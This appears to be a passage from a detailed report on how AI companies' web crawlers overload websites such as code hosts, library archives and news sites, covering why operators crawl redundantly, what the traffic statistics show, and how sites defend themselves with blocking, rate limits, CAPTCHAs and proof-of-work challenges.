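Sites can solve the freshness problem by publishing changes. Geofabrik, a German company, offers regional extracts of OpenStreetMap. Its post *Download responsibly!* (Ramm, 2025) recommends a program that checks the age of a local copy and fetches only what has changed since. Ramm estimates that this saves about 98 percent of the traffic, so a daily update of a 20-gigabyte file takes about 0.4 gigabytes. The operator still has to keep the old copy and run separate code for this one source.

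### Many copies of the same page

If 20 companies each copy the million-page site monthly, its server handles 20 million requests a month, when a single shared crawl would need only one million. The companies waste money too. Each pays $300, so together they spend $6,000 a month, twice the one-time cost of code that all of them could use. Sharing would save them money even if they ignored the site's costs.

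AI developers mostly don't share the data they collect, probably for several reasons. They compete partly on the quality of their training data, and a company that hands over its collection also reveals what it has. Giving another company a copy of copyrighted text may carry more legal risk than keeping one. Petrillo and Müller, who found duplicate crawling even between teams at one company, add that newer companies often don't understand how much their crawling burdens the sites.

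Developers also collect the same material again over time. Proxyway reports that AI companies now make up the largest share of customers at the proxy company NetNut, and that at least one of NetNut's biggest customers uses its connections for training language models. Such customers use a great deal of traffic while they collect data, then much less until the next round. NetNut told investors that this happens because leading labs refresh their datasets and test new designs. This is better evidence that AI developers buy proxy traffic than the marketing described earlier, but it does not show which sites they visited or how much of each round duplicated pages they already had.

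Common Crawl's public copies could make some of this duplication unnecessary, and other operators could use them as Kagi does. When Kagi starts on a new site, it first takes whatever pages the latest monthly snapshot has, extracts their links, and sends its own crawler only to addresses it hasn't yet visited. Altran calls the snapshot "orders of magnitude cheaper" than fetching the same pages live, and using it also spares the site those requests.

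But Kagi still crawls millions of pages a day, because Common Crawl's monthly snapshot of billions of pages is neither complete nor fresh enough for a search engine. Common Crawl also doesn't provide every image on a site, or pages that the site's robots.txt closes to it. Banning Common Crawl can therefore increase the crawling a site receives. Suppose 15 of the 20 companies would have settled for Common Crawl's copy. The site would then get six crawls a month, one from Common Crawl and five from the other companies. If the site bans Common Crawl, and the 15 companies ignore the ban and send their own crawlers, it gets 20. If all the companies obey the site's rules, the ban doesn't cause this increase.

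### Carelessness, haste and other explanations

The model assumes that operators know what they are doing and compare costs, but some do not. Ramm writes that individual users have downloaded the same 20-gigabyte file hundreds of times a day for several days. One user downloaded the file for Italy almost 10,000 times in 24 hours, about once every nine seconds. The cost of writing site-specific code cannot explain this behaviour, because these users had already found the bulk download. Ramm suspects unmonitored scripts, such as one that keeps retrying because the disk is full. Nothing indicates that AI companies were responsible, so the example shows how automated downloads go wrong in general.

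The SQLite crawl also looks more like carelessness than an attempt to save money. The repository holds more than 34,000 versions, or over a billion pairs to compare, which would have taken the crawler more than three years at a million pages a day. If the average page were 50 kilobytes, traffic would have cost $150 a day at $3 a gigabyte. Cloning the repository and running Fossil on the copy, as Beal advised, might take an engineer an afternoon, or about $400. The crawl would have cost more than that by its third day, so an operator who was watching would probably have stopped it.

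Watching also costs money. An operator with a million sites in its queue may reasonably decide not to look at any of them unless the total bill rises, which makes carelessness hard to distinguish from cost-saving. Careful people run into the same trouble. Slatian's crawler obeyed robots.txt and still tripped a trap meant for bad bots, because the file didn't list the trap. Chan followed robots.txt, gave contact details and waited at least 70 seconds between requests to the same site, but the lists of links from a few very large sites, including wikipedia.org, still filled his machines' memory. He dropped the worst sites from the crawl by hand, which was quicker than writing code for any of them.

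A generic spider that politely waits 70 seconds between requests to the same site, as Chan's did, needs 810 days to crawl a million-page site. Chan avoided this by taking only about a thousand pages from each of a million sites. An operator that wants all of a large site within a month has to use the dump or send requests much faster, and only the dump needs new code.

OpenStreetMap's administrators suspected hurried programming. According to Kazazi's minutes, the project's place-search service was receiving 1,800 requests a second from a single IP address, and many requests seemed to come from "vibe coding", in which someone has an AI tool write a program without studying the result. A scraper that sends so many requests from one address isn't trying to hide, which suggests that its programmer did not know it would cause trouble. However, the administrators had no direct evidence about the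 programmers, and the traffic from 100,000 home connections looks more deliberate.

#### Avoiding a licence

OpenStreetMap's licensing group suggested in its minutes that scrapers might also have a legal motive. The licence is clearly stated beside the planet file, the project's bulk download, but not on the pages for individual objects, so a scraper might later deny having seen the terms. The group also noted that the project's database licence does not hold for a single object. An operator with cautious lawyers might therefore prefer to scrape the pages.

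Licence avoidance may explain some of the traffic to OpenStreetMap, but it can't be the general explanation, because MusicBrainz, SQLite and Wikipedia would have the same problem without it. MusicBrainz has placed most of its data under CC0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, and scrapers still load the site page by page. SQLite's code is in the public domain, so its repository has no licence to avoid. Wikipedia's articles carry the same licence whether a reader opens them one at a time or downloads them all.

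#### Why operators risk breaking a source they need

AI companies depend on the sites they crawl, and EFF warns them not to damage the open web "in a short-sighted rush for training data". Operators lose a source of data when a site shuts down or restricts access, so they have a reason to protect sites even without outside pressure.

An operator that crawls fast keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the expected loss from the site closing. Suppose that a site is worth $10,000 to each of 20 operators, and that one operator's fast crawl raises the chance of the site closing by one percentage point. The expected loss is $100 for that operator and $2,000 for all 20 together. If crawling slowly would cost the operator $500, it will crawl fast. An operator that already has a copy of the site loses even less if the site closes, because it misses only future updates and its rivals can no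 longer get the same material.

Hipp guessed that whoever ran the SQLite crawl had limited it to avoid overwhelming the site and attracting attention. If so, the operator misjudged what a server with only four processors could handle, or didn't know how much work each page took. The server could easily have handled the same million requests a day for ready-made pages. A page that takes a quarter of a second to compute looks much like any other from outside, so an operator can nearly take a site down even while wanting it to stay up.

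### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different responses to changes that a site can make.

| If the main cause is | Then crawling should fall when |
|---|---|
| The cost of code for each site | Many sites offer dumps in one shared format |
| Not knowing about the dump | Error messages and pages point to it |
| Gaps in the dump | The site adds media, finished text or frequent updates |
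| Avoiding the licence | The licence appears on every page |

In March 2026, OpenStreetMap's administrators decided to put links to their policies in error messages and in responses from the place-search service, partly so that AI coding tools would read them. The change offers a reasonable way to test whether ignorance explains the scraping. If requests from scripts fell sharply afterwards while the hidden traffic from home connections continued, the two kinds of traffic would probably have different causes. The administrators would need to compare the results with a similar service that lacked the links, because surges also end on their own, as SQLite's did within a week.

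Server logs could help identify careless crawling. An operator that crawls to save money has no reason to fetch an unchanged page twice in an hour, so frequent repeats suggest a fault or several crawlers that do not share data. Sites can look for repeats when a crawler identifies itself, but not when each request comes from a different home internet connection, because they cannot tell which requests come from the same operator.

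The cost model is an inference from prices, because no AI developer has published the internal documents that would test it most directly. An engineering plan that compared the price of an importer with a proxy bill would support the model, and a message from an engineer surprised to learn that a dump existed would count against it. The model explains why a company would crawl the many ordinary sites on the web, but it fits SQLite less well, because cloning the repository was probably cheaper for the operator too.

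## Why the problem is not specific to one platform

An operator that writes no code for particular sites never has to learn how those sites work. It also never learns how many pages each server can build in a second, so its spider treats a library catalogue and a games forum alike. This is why crawler overload can happen to almost any public website. The argument has three premises:

1. Generic spiders visit every site they can reach.
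2. They do not adjust to what a site can bear.
3. Many operators run them independently of one another.

If all three are true, the load on a site depends on how many pages it has and how much work each one takes to serve, and hardly at all on its subject or owner. Each premise has exceptions, which help explain why some sites see no trouble.

### How spiders reach obscure sites

A crawler follows links, so it can reach a site that few people know about. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a project that helps museums and libraries open their collections online, asked such institutions about bots. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* describes one institution whose semi-private archive had a handful of visitors a day. Bots found the archive and immediately overwhelmed it, although other parts of the same system handled similar traffic.

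One of the institutions saw a large increase in bot traffic in 2021, others saw one in 2022 or 2023, and several first had trouble in early 2025. Weinberg thinks existing operators kept finding new sources while new operators kept starting up. The bots seemed to behave the same whether or not a collection was openly licensed.

Bots also sent thousands of searches, seconds apart, to the University of Maryland's catalogue of musical scores on October 4–6, 2025. *Attack of the Bots! AI Harvesters and Libraries* (Dohe, 2025) reproduces some of them, including one for pieces with six trombones, an alto saxophone, a clarinet, a flute, an oboe and percussion. The bots generated such searches by following the links for every combination of the catalogue's filters.

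Some administrators have not seen heavy AI crawler traffic. In the forum thread *Are other instance admins running into AI crawlers impacting availability?*, one operator of a small social-network server reported no unusual crawler activity, while others were blocking crawlers. A commenter on the technology site OSnews found that known AI bots sent his websites far less traffic than Bing and Google did. Crawlers have to choose which links to follow first, so they may not visit a site with few links pointing to it for years, and they may never reach pages behind a login. Crawlers therefore tend to visit every site they can reach over time, but that tendency is a poor guide to how much traffic any one site will get in a given month.

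### Why crawlers don't slow down

One of Weinberg's charts shows the processor load on a collection's server over one hour. The load stayed below 25 percent until shortly before 12:20, when bots pushed it to 100 percent. The staff rebooted the server, but when it came back at about 12:37, the load immediately returned to 100 percent because the bots were still sending requests. The bots had gone by 12:55.

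Adding capacity may not help. Amell (2025) summarises a blog post by Eric Hellman, which describes AI bots that use every connection a server offers and send more requests when the site adds capacity. A crawler can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose a crawler runs 1,000 loops, each requesting its next page as soon as the last one arrives, and the site can build 40 pages a second. The loops wait 25 seconds for each page, and so do readers in the same queue. If the owner doubles the server's capacity, the crawler fetches 80 pages a second and everyone still waits 12.5 seconds. The crawler slows down when the server does, but only after it has taken all the capacity.

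Adding capacity worked better for Kevin Fenzi, who helps run the servers of Fedora, a community-built version of Linux. In *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, a Fedora forum thread from December 2025, another user warned that buying more hardware was an arms race against companies with unlimited money. Fenzi replied that the scrapers were probably sending "only a small part of their army" to Fedora, and that one server had coped much better since he enlarged it. Some crawlers also limit their own traffic, as Chan's did by waiting between requests to the same site. So the premise is true of many crawlers, but a site with enough spare capacity can sometimes handle their traffic.

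### How many operators there are

Site owners blame different companies for the traffic, which suggests that no single company causes most of the trouble. Xe Iaso, a software developer, traced the traffic that brought down a small code server to Amazon, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Devs Say AI Crawlers Dominate Traffic*. Dennis Schubert, who works on the social network Diaspora, attributed 70 percent of its web traffic to AI companies, including a quarter to OpenAI, 15 percent to Amazon and 4.3 percent to Anthropic. Some of these names may be false, but one of Weinberg's respondents logged ten named bots in 30 days, and it is unlikely that one impostor sent them all.

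More people can also run crawlers now. James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, which looks after 65 million images of historical documents, told Amell that AI tools make a crawler trivially easy to write. Someone who cannot program has no way to tell whether that crawler behaves responsibly.

Disguised traffic makes the operators hard to count, because a million home connections may be carrying requests for one customer of a proxy service or for fifty. The number of operators that identify themselves is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows the real number.

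A website overloaded by a single operator's crawler can complain to that operator. The same OSnews commenter once found Bing's crawler overwhelming a client's website, wrote to the team at Bing, and got a fix fairly quickly. Complaining works less well when the crawlers belong to dozens of operators, some of them anonymous.

### The combined load

The traffic from crawlers that each copy a whole site is easy to estimate:

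requests per second = operators × pages ÷ revisit time

Take a site with 750,000 pages, about as many as LWN's archive, and suppose that 50 operators each read all of it once a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the site receives

50 × 750,000 ÷ 604,800 ≈ 62 requests a second.

Each of the 50 operators sends only about 1.2 page requests a second. If the site can build 40 pages a second, like the small site in earlier examples, one operator uses about 3 percent of its capacity, and all 50 together need 155 percent.

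If one operator halves its crawler's speed, the total falls from 62.0 to 61.4 requests a second, and no reader notices. To leave half the site's capacity for readers, the crawlers would have to stay under 20 requests a second combined, so all 50 would have to spread each crawl over 22 days instead of seven. If only 25 did so, the total would be 41, and the site would still be overloaded.

The considerate operator also can't work out the right speed, because it depends on how many other operators there are. With 100 operators, each crawl would have to take 43 days. Even one spider running a thousand loops with no pause will use up whatever capacity the polite ones leave free. The problem would be solved if every operator slowed down, but one doing so alone barely helps.

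The result is sensitive to two assumptions, that there are 50 operators and that each visits weekly. Schubert reported that crawlers returned to Diaspora's pages every six hours. One operator revisiting 750,000 pages that often would send 35 requests a second. But many operators copy only part of a large site. Chan took about a thousand pages from each site, and 50 operators each copying that many pages a week would send the example site one request every 12 seconds.

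Averages also hide bursts. Suppose only ten operators read the site each week, and together they average 12 requests a second, which the site can easily handle. But each operator does its whole week's reading on one randomly chosen day, sending 8.7 requests a second that day. Usually no more than two are active on the same day. On about 0.8 percent of days, or three days a year, five or more are active, and the site receives more than 43 requests a second. The server is therefore overloaded every few months, and no single operator is responsible.

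### Code hosts

Many of the best-documented cases come from code hosting sites. On March 17, 2025, DeVault reported that SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week. Crawlers were requesting every saved change in every project, every page of every project's history, and the "blame" view, which shows who last edited each line of a file.

Two days later, a crawler temporarily cut off developers at KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, from their code server. According to Libre News' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025), the requests came from a range of Alibaba's IP addresses and were labeled as coming from Microsoft's Edge browser. Alibaba rents servers to other companies, so the addresses don't show who ran the crawler.

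GNOME, another desktop project, had been struggling since November 2024. It put a proof-of-work program called Anubis in front of its code server, which then received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours. Only 3 percent passed the challenge. Libre News concluded that 97 percent of the traffic came from bots, which is probably a little high, because the challenge also stops people who give up waiting and harmless programs that cannot do the computation. The traffic averaged only about nine requests a second, which is trivial for a site that serves most of its pages from a cache.

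Fedora's administrators blocked all traffic from Brazil for a time in early 2025 to keep services running, and one contributor said the infrastructure had been "regularly down for weeks". The trouble in December 2025 came mostly from hundreds of thousands of separate IP addresses. Fenzi said a setting in Fedora's load balancer, the program that passes requests to the servers behind it, made matters worse. The load balancer regularly checked one server and treated it as down if it took more than ten seconds to answer, so a slow server became unavailable to everyone.

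The reports continued in 2026. On March 13, Takhar (2026) wrote in *AI bot blocker* that AI bots were "hammering" the code server of RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices, and listed eight kinds of page he had limited. In August, Viernickel (2026) was still fighting bots on the server of the main Haskell compiler and reported "little wins".

### Libraries, archives and museums

Two surveys in April 2025 looked for the problem outside the software world. In one, by the GLAM-E Lab, 39 of 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania reported a recent rise in traffic. Of those 39, 27 attributed the rise at least partly to bots, and another seven thought bots might be responsible.

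The bots usually came in bursts. One collection had about 500 visits on an ordinary day, but roughly once a month it had around 10,000. Another went down for about three minutes a day. "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," one respondent said. Others had seen bots but no noticeable effect.

The second survey came from the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), whose members publish research papers and data for anyone to read. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) is based on responses from 66 repositories, of which 22 were in Canada and the United States, 22 in Europe, and most of the rest in Latin America, Asia and Australasia. The trade news service Knowledgespeak reports that over 90 percent encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and that many had disruptions. Amell writes that over 90 percent had problems with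 aggressive bots, which is a stronger claim because a repository can encounter bots without having problems.

According to Dohe, the services that keep the University of Maryland's library systems online during crawler overloads cost thousands of dollars a year, and staff often have to restore sites outside working hours.

### Small hosts and news sites

Bear is a small blog-hosting service. In one day, its founder, Herman, blocked about 500,000 requests, or nearly six a second, from bots that gave their real purpose. He says in *The Great Scrape* that these were a small minority of the scrapers, and that most posed as browsers and requested tens of thousands of pages in short bursts. His defences were working by the time he wrote, and bots had slowed Bear only once in the previous month.

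The Vulkan Hardware Database, which collects reports on what graphics cards can do, is run by one person. Its pages are short, but the server has to query a database for each one. According to the maintainer's post *Vulkan Hardware Database Availability* (2025), AI bots trying to follow every link sometimes made up more than 95 percent of the traffic. To protect its other customers, the hosting company blocked traffic from several countries, which also stopped people there from sending in reports.

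News sites have had the same trouble. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, September 2026) reported that bots copying the archives of EN World, which covers tabletop games, had badly slowed the site. The Decoder, a publication about AI, had repeated outages from May 17, 2026. The news digest Tokenfeed says that crawlers used up The Decoder's database connections and that the publication named Perplexity as a notable contributor. A database accepts a limited number of connections at a time, so when crawlers hold them all, a reader's page can't load even if the server has spare processing power.

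### Large archives and small budgets

A site buys enough capacity for its readers, but crawler traffic grows with the size of its archive. LWN's archive gets bigger every year even if its readership doesn't. The problem is worst for sites with a huge archive, few readers and little money, which describes many libraries and volunteer projects.

The work per page matters at least as much as the number of pages. The small site has 20 worker processes. If 62 requests arrive each second, the share of its capacity they need is 62 × (seconds per page) ÷ 20. Some illustrative times give very different results for the same crawl:

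| Kind of page | Time per page | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made file | 0.001 seconds | 0.3% |
| Simple database page | 0.1 seconds | 31% |
| Page in the earlier examples | 0.5 seconds | 155% |
| Long file history | 2 seconds | 620% |

During a slowdown in December 2025, Fedora's administrators found that scrapers were requesting the blame and history pages for the Linux kernel, one of the largest software projects in existence. For each request, the server had to run a program and wait for its output, which delayed everyone else. The administrators blocked those two kinds of page and service returned to normal, even though the scrapers kept reading other pages, which were quick to produce.

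A site with enough money can buy the capacity to serve pages that take a lot of computation. Ryabitsev estimated that bots sent git.kernel.org about seven million requests a day, or 81 a second, many of which required the server to search the code's history. The bots used about a third of the site's processing capacity without overwhelming it, but the same traffic would have brought down a small site.

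A static site, which consists of ready-made files, is affected least, but it still has to send those files. At 100 kilobytes a page, the example crawl would transfer about 16 terabytes a month. That would cost about $800 at five cents a gigabyte, though many static sites use a free or cheap CDN. Large files can make even a static site expensive to run, as Read the Docs found when blocking AI crawlers cut its traffic by three-quarters.

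### Why the percentages disagree

These cases show overload at individual sites. Several companies also measure automated traffic across thousands of sites, and their figures seem to conflict.

Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that, by Cloudflare's count, all bots together made up nearly a third of web traffic, and Cloudflare's staff gave about the same share in April 2026. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that Fastly, a rival CDN company, put the share at 49 percent. The 13 percent in the title covers only bots from AI companies and comes from 51Degrees, a data company that analysed more than three billion visits over the year to May 2026.

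| Measured by | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 and 2026 | All bots, in web traffic | About a third |
| Fastly | All bots, in web traffic | 49% |
| 51Degrees, year to May 2026 | AI companies' bots, in visits | 13%, up from 8% |
| Fastly, 2025 | Training crawlers, in bot traffic | 80% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Training crawlers, in classified crawler requests | 52% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. AI companies' crawlers are only one kind of bot, alongside search engine crawlers, uptime checkers and spam programs, so 13 percent and 49 percent could both be right. Red Hot Cyber does not make clear whether Fastly's 80 percent is a share of all bot traffic or only of AI bot traffic. It cannot be a share of all web traffic if bots make up less than half. The 52 percent for training looks much lower partly because Cloudflare counted mixed-purpose crawlers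 separately.

Some figures change meaning as people repeat them. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says Cloudflare estimates that "AI bots" make up over half of all web traffic. Cloudflare's published share for *all* bots is well below half, so the centre has probably applied an estimate for automated traffic in general to AI bots alone.

A crawler's share of traffic also depends on whether a site counts visitors, pages or requests. Suppose 1,000 readers visit a site in a day and each opens four pages. Each page takes 25 requests, including those for images, scripts and other files. A crawler fetches 10,000 pages without the extra files and sends each request from a different home connection.

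| What is counted | Readers | Crawler | Crawler's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Pages | 4,000 | 10,000 | 71% |
| Visits | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

If the same crawler used a single address, it would count as one visit, or 0.1 percent of visits. None of these numbers measures load, which also depends on how much work each request causes, as it did at Wikimedia.

Finally, bot counts miss any bot that is mistaken for a person. 51Degrees left out Google's main crawler because it could not separate AI use from ordinary search, and Benjamin notes that it may have counted disguised scrapers as human visitors. Small sites also mistake bots for people. In *The Modern Reality of Online Publishing Comes For Opus*, Morehead (2026) describes learning in October 2026, from a sudden fall in visitor numbers, that some of his apparent readers had been bots.

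Comparing one method's results over time avoids some of this. The 51Degrees share rose from 8 to 13 percent in a year. Benjamin calls this a 62.5 percent increase in AI bot traffic, but that is the growth in AI bots' share of traffic (13 ÷ 8 = 1.625). If total traffic also grew, AI bot traffic grew by more than 62.5 percent. The rise could also reflect better detection.

Crawler traffic is uneven across companies and sites. Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1 percent of the visits 51Degrees analysed, Meta's for 2.9 percent, and OpenAI's for only 0.09 percent. At Diaspora, OpenAI had been by far the largest source. The two counts used different units and came from different years, which may explain the difference, but it is also quite possible for a company to barely visit most sites and flood one of them.

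### Who reports trouble and who sells protection

People whose website has recently collapsed are more likely to answer a survey about the problem, and Weinberg says his report almost certainly has a strong response bias. Of the 43 institutions that answered, 63 percent had rising traffic and blamed bots for it. If the invitation had reached 500 institutions and none of those that didn't answer had trouble, the true rate would be about 5 percent. COAR's survey has the same weakness, and some institutions may have answered both.

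The surveys may also undercount overload, because some institutions may not know that bots are slowing their sites. Few of Weinberg's respondents were tracking bots before a crisis, and the leaders of one institution had rejected a proposal to monitor them as not worth the cost. This undercounting probably doesn't cancel out the response bias, so the surveys are poor evidence of how common overload is.

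Crawler overload doesn't appear to be confined to one kind of site. A band-music catalogue, a graphics card database and a games magazine all had the problem, though they share neither an owner nor an audience. These sites could still be a misleading sample if they have some unusual feature in common. The most obvious shared feature is that most of them build pages from a database, but those are the sites we would expect crawlers to overload.

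The commercial figures come from Cloudflare and Fastly, which sell protection against bots and gain if customers think the threat is large. Some of Weinberg's respondents doubted Cloudflare's counts for this reason. But the argument that the problem spans platforms would hold without the companies' network-wide percentages. Fenzi has a "strong aversion" to depending on companies like Cloudflare and was describing Fedora's own servers, and Wikimedia runs its own CDN. The vendors also don't always exaggerate, since Cloudflare's staff described the effect of AI crawlers on its cache as still relatively limited.

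### Whether the sites are just inefficient

In the Fedora thread, Michael Winters wondered why scrapers that only read pages were exhausting Fedora's processors. He wrote that this "smells like a target for optimization". Fenzi agreed that there was room for improvement, but Fedora was about to replace the software, and few people wanted to spend time on it.

GNOME did make such an improvement. The cost of sending out copies of its code had grown so much that it temporarily redirected people who weren't logged in to copies on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *GNOME GitLab Git traffic caching* (2026) explains that GNOME's server used to prepare a new package of files for every download, whereas a cache at Fastly now stores the package and sends it again for identical requests. Veri reports in *Infrastructure Update* that this and other measures were already reducing costs and that GNOME had ended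 the redirect.

The objection is partly right, because an inefficient site does suffer more and better software can help a great deal. But GNOME's cache works because many people download the same files, and crawlers don't read sites that way. GNOME also had the support of Fastly, a sponsor with a worldwide network.

Inefficiency may also have been a sensible choice when the sites were built. If ten people a day open a file's history, a two-second wait matters little, and a programmer's week is better used on other work. Optimizing the page becomes worthwhile only when crawlers request it thousands of times a day, and even then the gain may not last. If the small site cut its time per page from 0.5 seconds to 0.05, the 50 weekly crawls would need 16 percent of its capacity instead of 155. If the operators then crawled daily, they would need 109 percent.

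The administrator of a public archive wrote in a comment on OSnews that the archive's robots.txt links to a complete, up-to-date list of its pages, so crawlers can find them efficiently. The file also tells crawlers not to use the search function, which takes the most computing power. Scrapers kept sending searches anyway. The archive would have had to buy more servers to answer them all, and the administrator saw no point in doing that if the scrapers would just send more searches.

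## What sites do to keep crawlers out, and what it costs readers

A site that cannot handle every request has to reject some before its server does the work of answering them. Any rule it uses will let in some crawlers and block some readers. The blocked readers are harder to count, because they usually just leave.

Nick Gray has tried most of the usual defences on PatronView, a database of American museum donors with 1.5 million profile pages. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), which he published on August 7, describes a year of these attempts. That week his server sent out 1.28 million full pages, but his visitor statistics recorded only 5,977 pageviews. The statistics miss anyone whose browser doesn't run JavaScript, but even if half his human readers blocked scripts, people would have opened fewer than 1 percent of the pages. The rest went to bots of every kind,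 including Google's crawler, whose visits he wants.

### Blocking crawlers by name

The simplest defence checks the User-Agent in each request against a list of unwanted crawlers and answers any match with a short "403 Forbidden" message. This takes almost no computing power and, unlike robots.txt, doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. It stops only crawlers that give their real names, but at PatronView these included some of the busiest.

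Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot requested 420,680 of Gray's pages in one week in June, about 60,000 a day. PPC Land's *PatronView blocks Amazon's AI crawler after 117,000 daily page reads* reports that after Gray blocked Claude-SearchBot, it made only about 25 attempts a day. Amazon's search crawler still made about 43,000 requests a day after he blocked it, down from about 117,000, but refusing a request cost Gray far less than serving a page.

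Blocking a search crawler can also keep people from finding the site. Gray thought this a small loss, since by his count Claude had sent him 12 visitors that week. News publishers may lose more. According to a Rutgers and Wharton working paper cited by PPC Land, publishers that banned AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The estimate in an earlier version was 23 percent, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

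In July 2026 Cloudflare began letting all its customers block training, search and agent bots separately, as Lee and Becker explain. A site can therefore refuse training crawlers and stay in the search indexes, but this doesn't help with a crawler that collects pages for both training and search.

### Blocking networks and countries

An IP address shows which network a request came from and roughly which country. Many sites block or challenge the addresses of cloud companies, because few people browse from a rented server. This also affects some readers, including people whose VPN runs through a data centre.

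Blocking a whole country catches many more. On April 22, 2026, PatronView received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, nearly all of them in China. Gray blocked China the next day and saw relief immediately. Similar waves then came from Vietnam and Singapore, and he blocked those countries too. Since 95.9 percent of his search visitors are American, he probably lost few readers. But the graphics card database described in the previous section had contributors all over the world, and its country blocks cut off people who were sending in data.

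Country blocks also don't stop crawlers that use home connections in the site's own country. In late July the number of addresses reaching PatronView each day rose from about 18,000 to 124,000. Most of the new addresses belonged to ordinary American internet providers, the same ones that Gray's readers use.

Bans on single addresses have become less useful for the same reason. Code4Lib's *Blocking Bots*, a set of shared notes by library technologists, records some success with fail2ban, a program that reads a server's log and bans addresses that make abusive requests. It worked against bots that went deep into the filters of library catalogues, but stopped working when the bots changed.

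One site owner got a large reduction without blocking any country. In *Crazy amount of guests*, a discussion among people who run forums on the XenForo software, the owner reported that daily visitors had fallen from between 800,000 and 1 million to just over 100,000. The owner made three changes:

- The server stopped accepting connections that did not come through Cloudflare.
- Cloudflare challenged visitors from a handful of networks made up entirely of servers.
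- A commercial service checked visitors to the search page for addresses that belong to residential proxies.

Search had caused most of the server's load, so the last change mattered most. The owner believes the remaining visitors are people, but a visitor count can't confirm that. A list of proxy addresses can also include ordinary households. If a family's television is relaying a stranger's requests without their knowledge, the family shares its address and may lose access to the search page too.

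### Rate limits

A rate limit stops a program that sends many requests from one address, as careless scripts usually do, but it does much less against a crawler that spreads its requests over many addresses. In August 2026 a scraper on Microsoft's Azure cloud took 23,000 pages from PatronView in one hour. It used more than 80 addresses, so each address fetched fewer than 300 pages, or about five a minute. A limit low enough to stop that would also block a person skimming profiles, and would block students at a university who share one address even sooner.

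A milder version slows suspicious visitors down. A commenter under Corbet's article who helps sites that run HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, recommends delaying suspicious requests by a few seconds. A reader mistaken for a bot then waits for the page instead of losing it, while a crawler trying to fetch pages quickly often moves on. The commenter also suggested signs that might separate browsers from bots, but another reader answered that the data-saving setting they use on a slow connection would make them look like a bot. The commenter took this as a perfect example of why such signs should only adjust the estimated probability that a visitor is a bot.

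Corbet's limits on whole blocks of addresses, together with fixes to a few slow spots in the server's configuration, ended the delays for LWN's readers for a while in early 2025, though the crawlers kept coming.

### CAPTCHAs and hidden checks

A CAPTCHA gives visitors a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures with a bus. Cloudflare's current version, the Managed Challenge, mostly examines the browser in the background and shows a puzzle only when necessary.

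Over 48 hours, Cloudflare issued 106,437 challenges to PatronView's visitors, who solved 252 of them, or 0.24 percent. Cloudflare's customer guidance page *Challenge Solve Rate (CSR)* suggests reconsidering a rule if visitors solve more than 3 percent of its challenges, because the rule is probably challenging people. By that standard, Gray's rules were very well targeted.

But a low solve rate does not show that readers got through. PatronView records around 500 visitors a day, or 1,000 in two days. If half a percent of the unsolved challenges, about 530, went to people who gave up or whose browsers failed the check, Gray would have lost about a third of his potential audience, and the solve rate would still have been 0.24 percent. He noticed that visitors from Iraq failed every challenge and took this as confirmation that they were bots, but real readers would also have failed if the challenge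 did not work on phones common in Iraq.

During the April flood, Gray saw an "alarming number" of bots get through the Managed Challenge. The United Nations University notes in an overview of these defences that AI programs can now solve image CAPTCHAs, often better than people can. The puzzles are still hard for many people with disabilities.

Hidden checks also slow pages down. Cloudflare had been adding a bot-detection script to every page of PatronView. On a mid-range phone it took 2,875 milliseconds, ten times as long as all of the site's own scripts combined. Gray switched it off on August 5, and within an hour the site's score on a standard test of mobile speed rose from 58 to 99 out of 100. The Azure scraper arrived five hours later, so the script had probably been keeping it out.

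Gray then replaced a measure that affected every reader with one that affects only a few. He added Azure and other large cloud companies to the networks whose visitors are challenged, and began challenging browsers that are years out of date. Only 0.54 percent of his real visitors had such a browser, and most of those used a long-term version of Firefox that he exempted. The people still affected are probably those with old devices. Over the next 24 hours, Cloudflare issued 63,969 challenges, and visitors solved 0.86 percent of them.

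### Proof of work

Anubis, the program that GNOME put in front of its code server, has become the best-known alternative for sites that don't want to rely on a company like Cloudflare. It stands between the visitor and the server and works like this:

1. A browser requests a page. Anubis sends back a short text, the challenge, along with a script.
2. The script adds a number to the challenge and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 64 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. Each digit is one of 16 characters, 0 to 9 or a to f, and the only way to learn the hash is to compute it.
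3. If the hash does not begin with enough zeros, the script tries another number.
4. When the script succeeds, the browser sends in the number. Anubis checks it by computing a single hash, then gives the browser a cookie that works as a pass to the site.

Each digit has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero, so getting zeros in the first *d* digits takes 16^*d* attempts on average, or 65,536 for four zeros. By chance, about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average.

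In *Anubis*, the security researcher Ormandy found that the program's code in August 2025 defaulted to four zeros and a seven-day life for each pass. Most people faced an easier puzzle in practice, because Techaro, the company behind Anubis, had introduced a scoring system in version 1.20.0 that summer. Its standard settings gave an ordinary browser two zeros, which take 256 attempts, and kept four for visitors that looked much more suspicious. Site administrators can change these numbers.

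#### What a puzzle costs a phone and a crawler

semiquaver, a commenter on a technology forum, measured about 100,000 hashes a second in the browser of an iPhone 17. Ormandy measured roughly 2.1 million a second on the smallest server that Google rents out, which is free. These speeds give the following average times:

| Zeros | Attempts | Recent phone | Small server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.003 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
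| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 168 seconds | 8 seconds |

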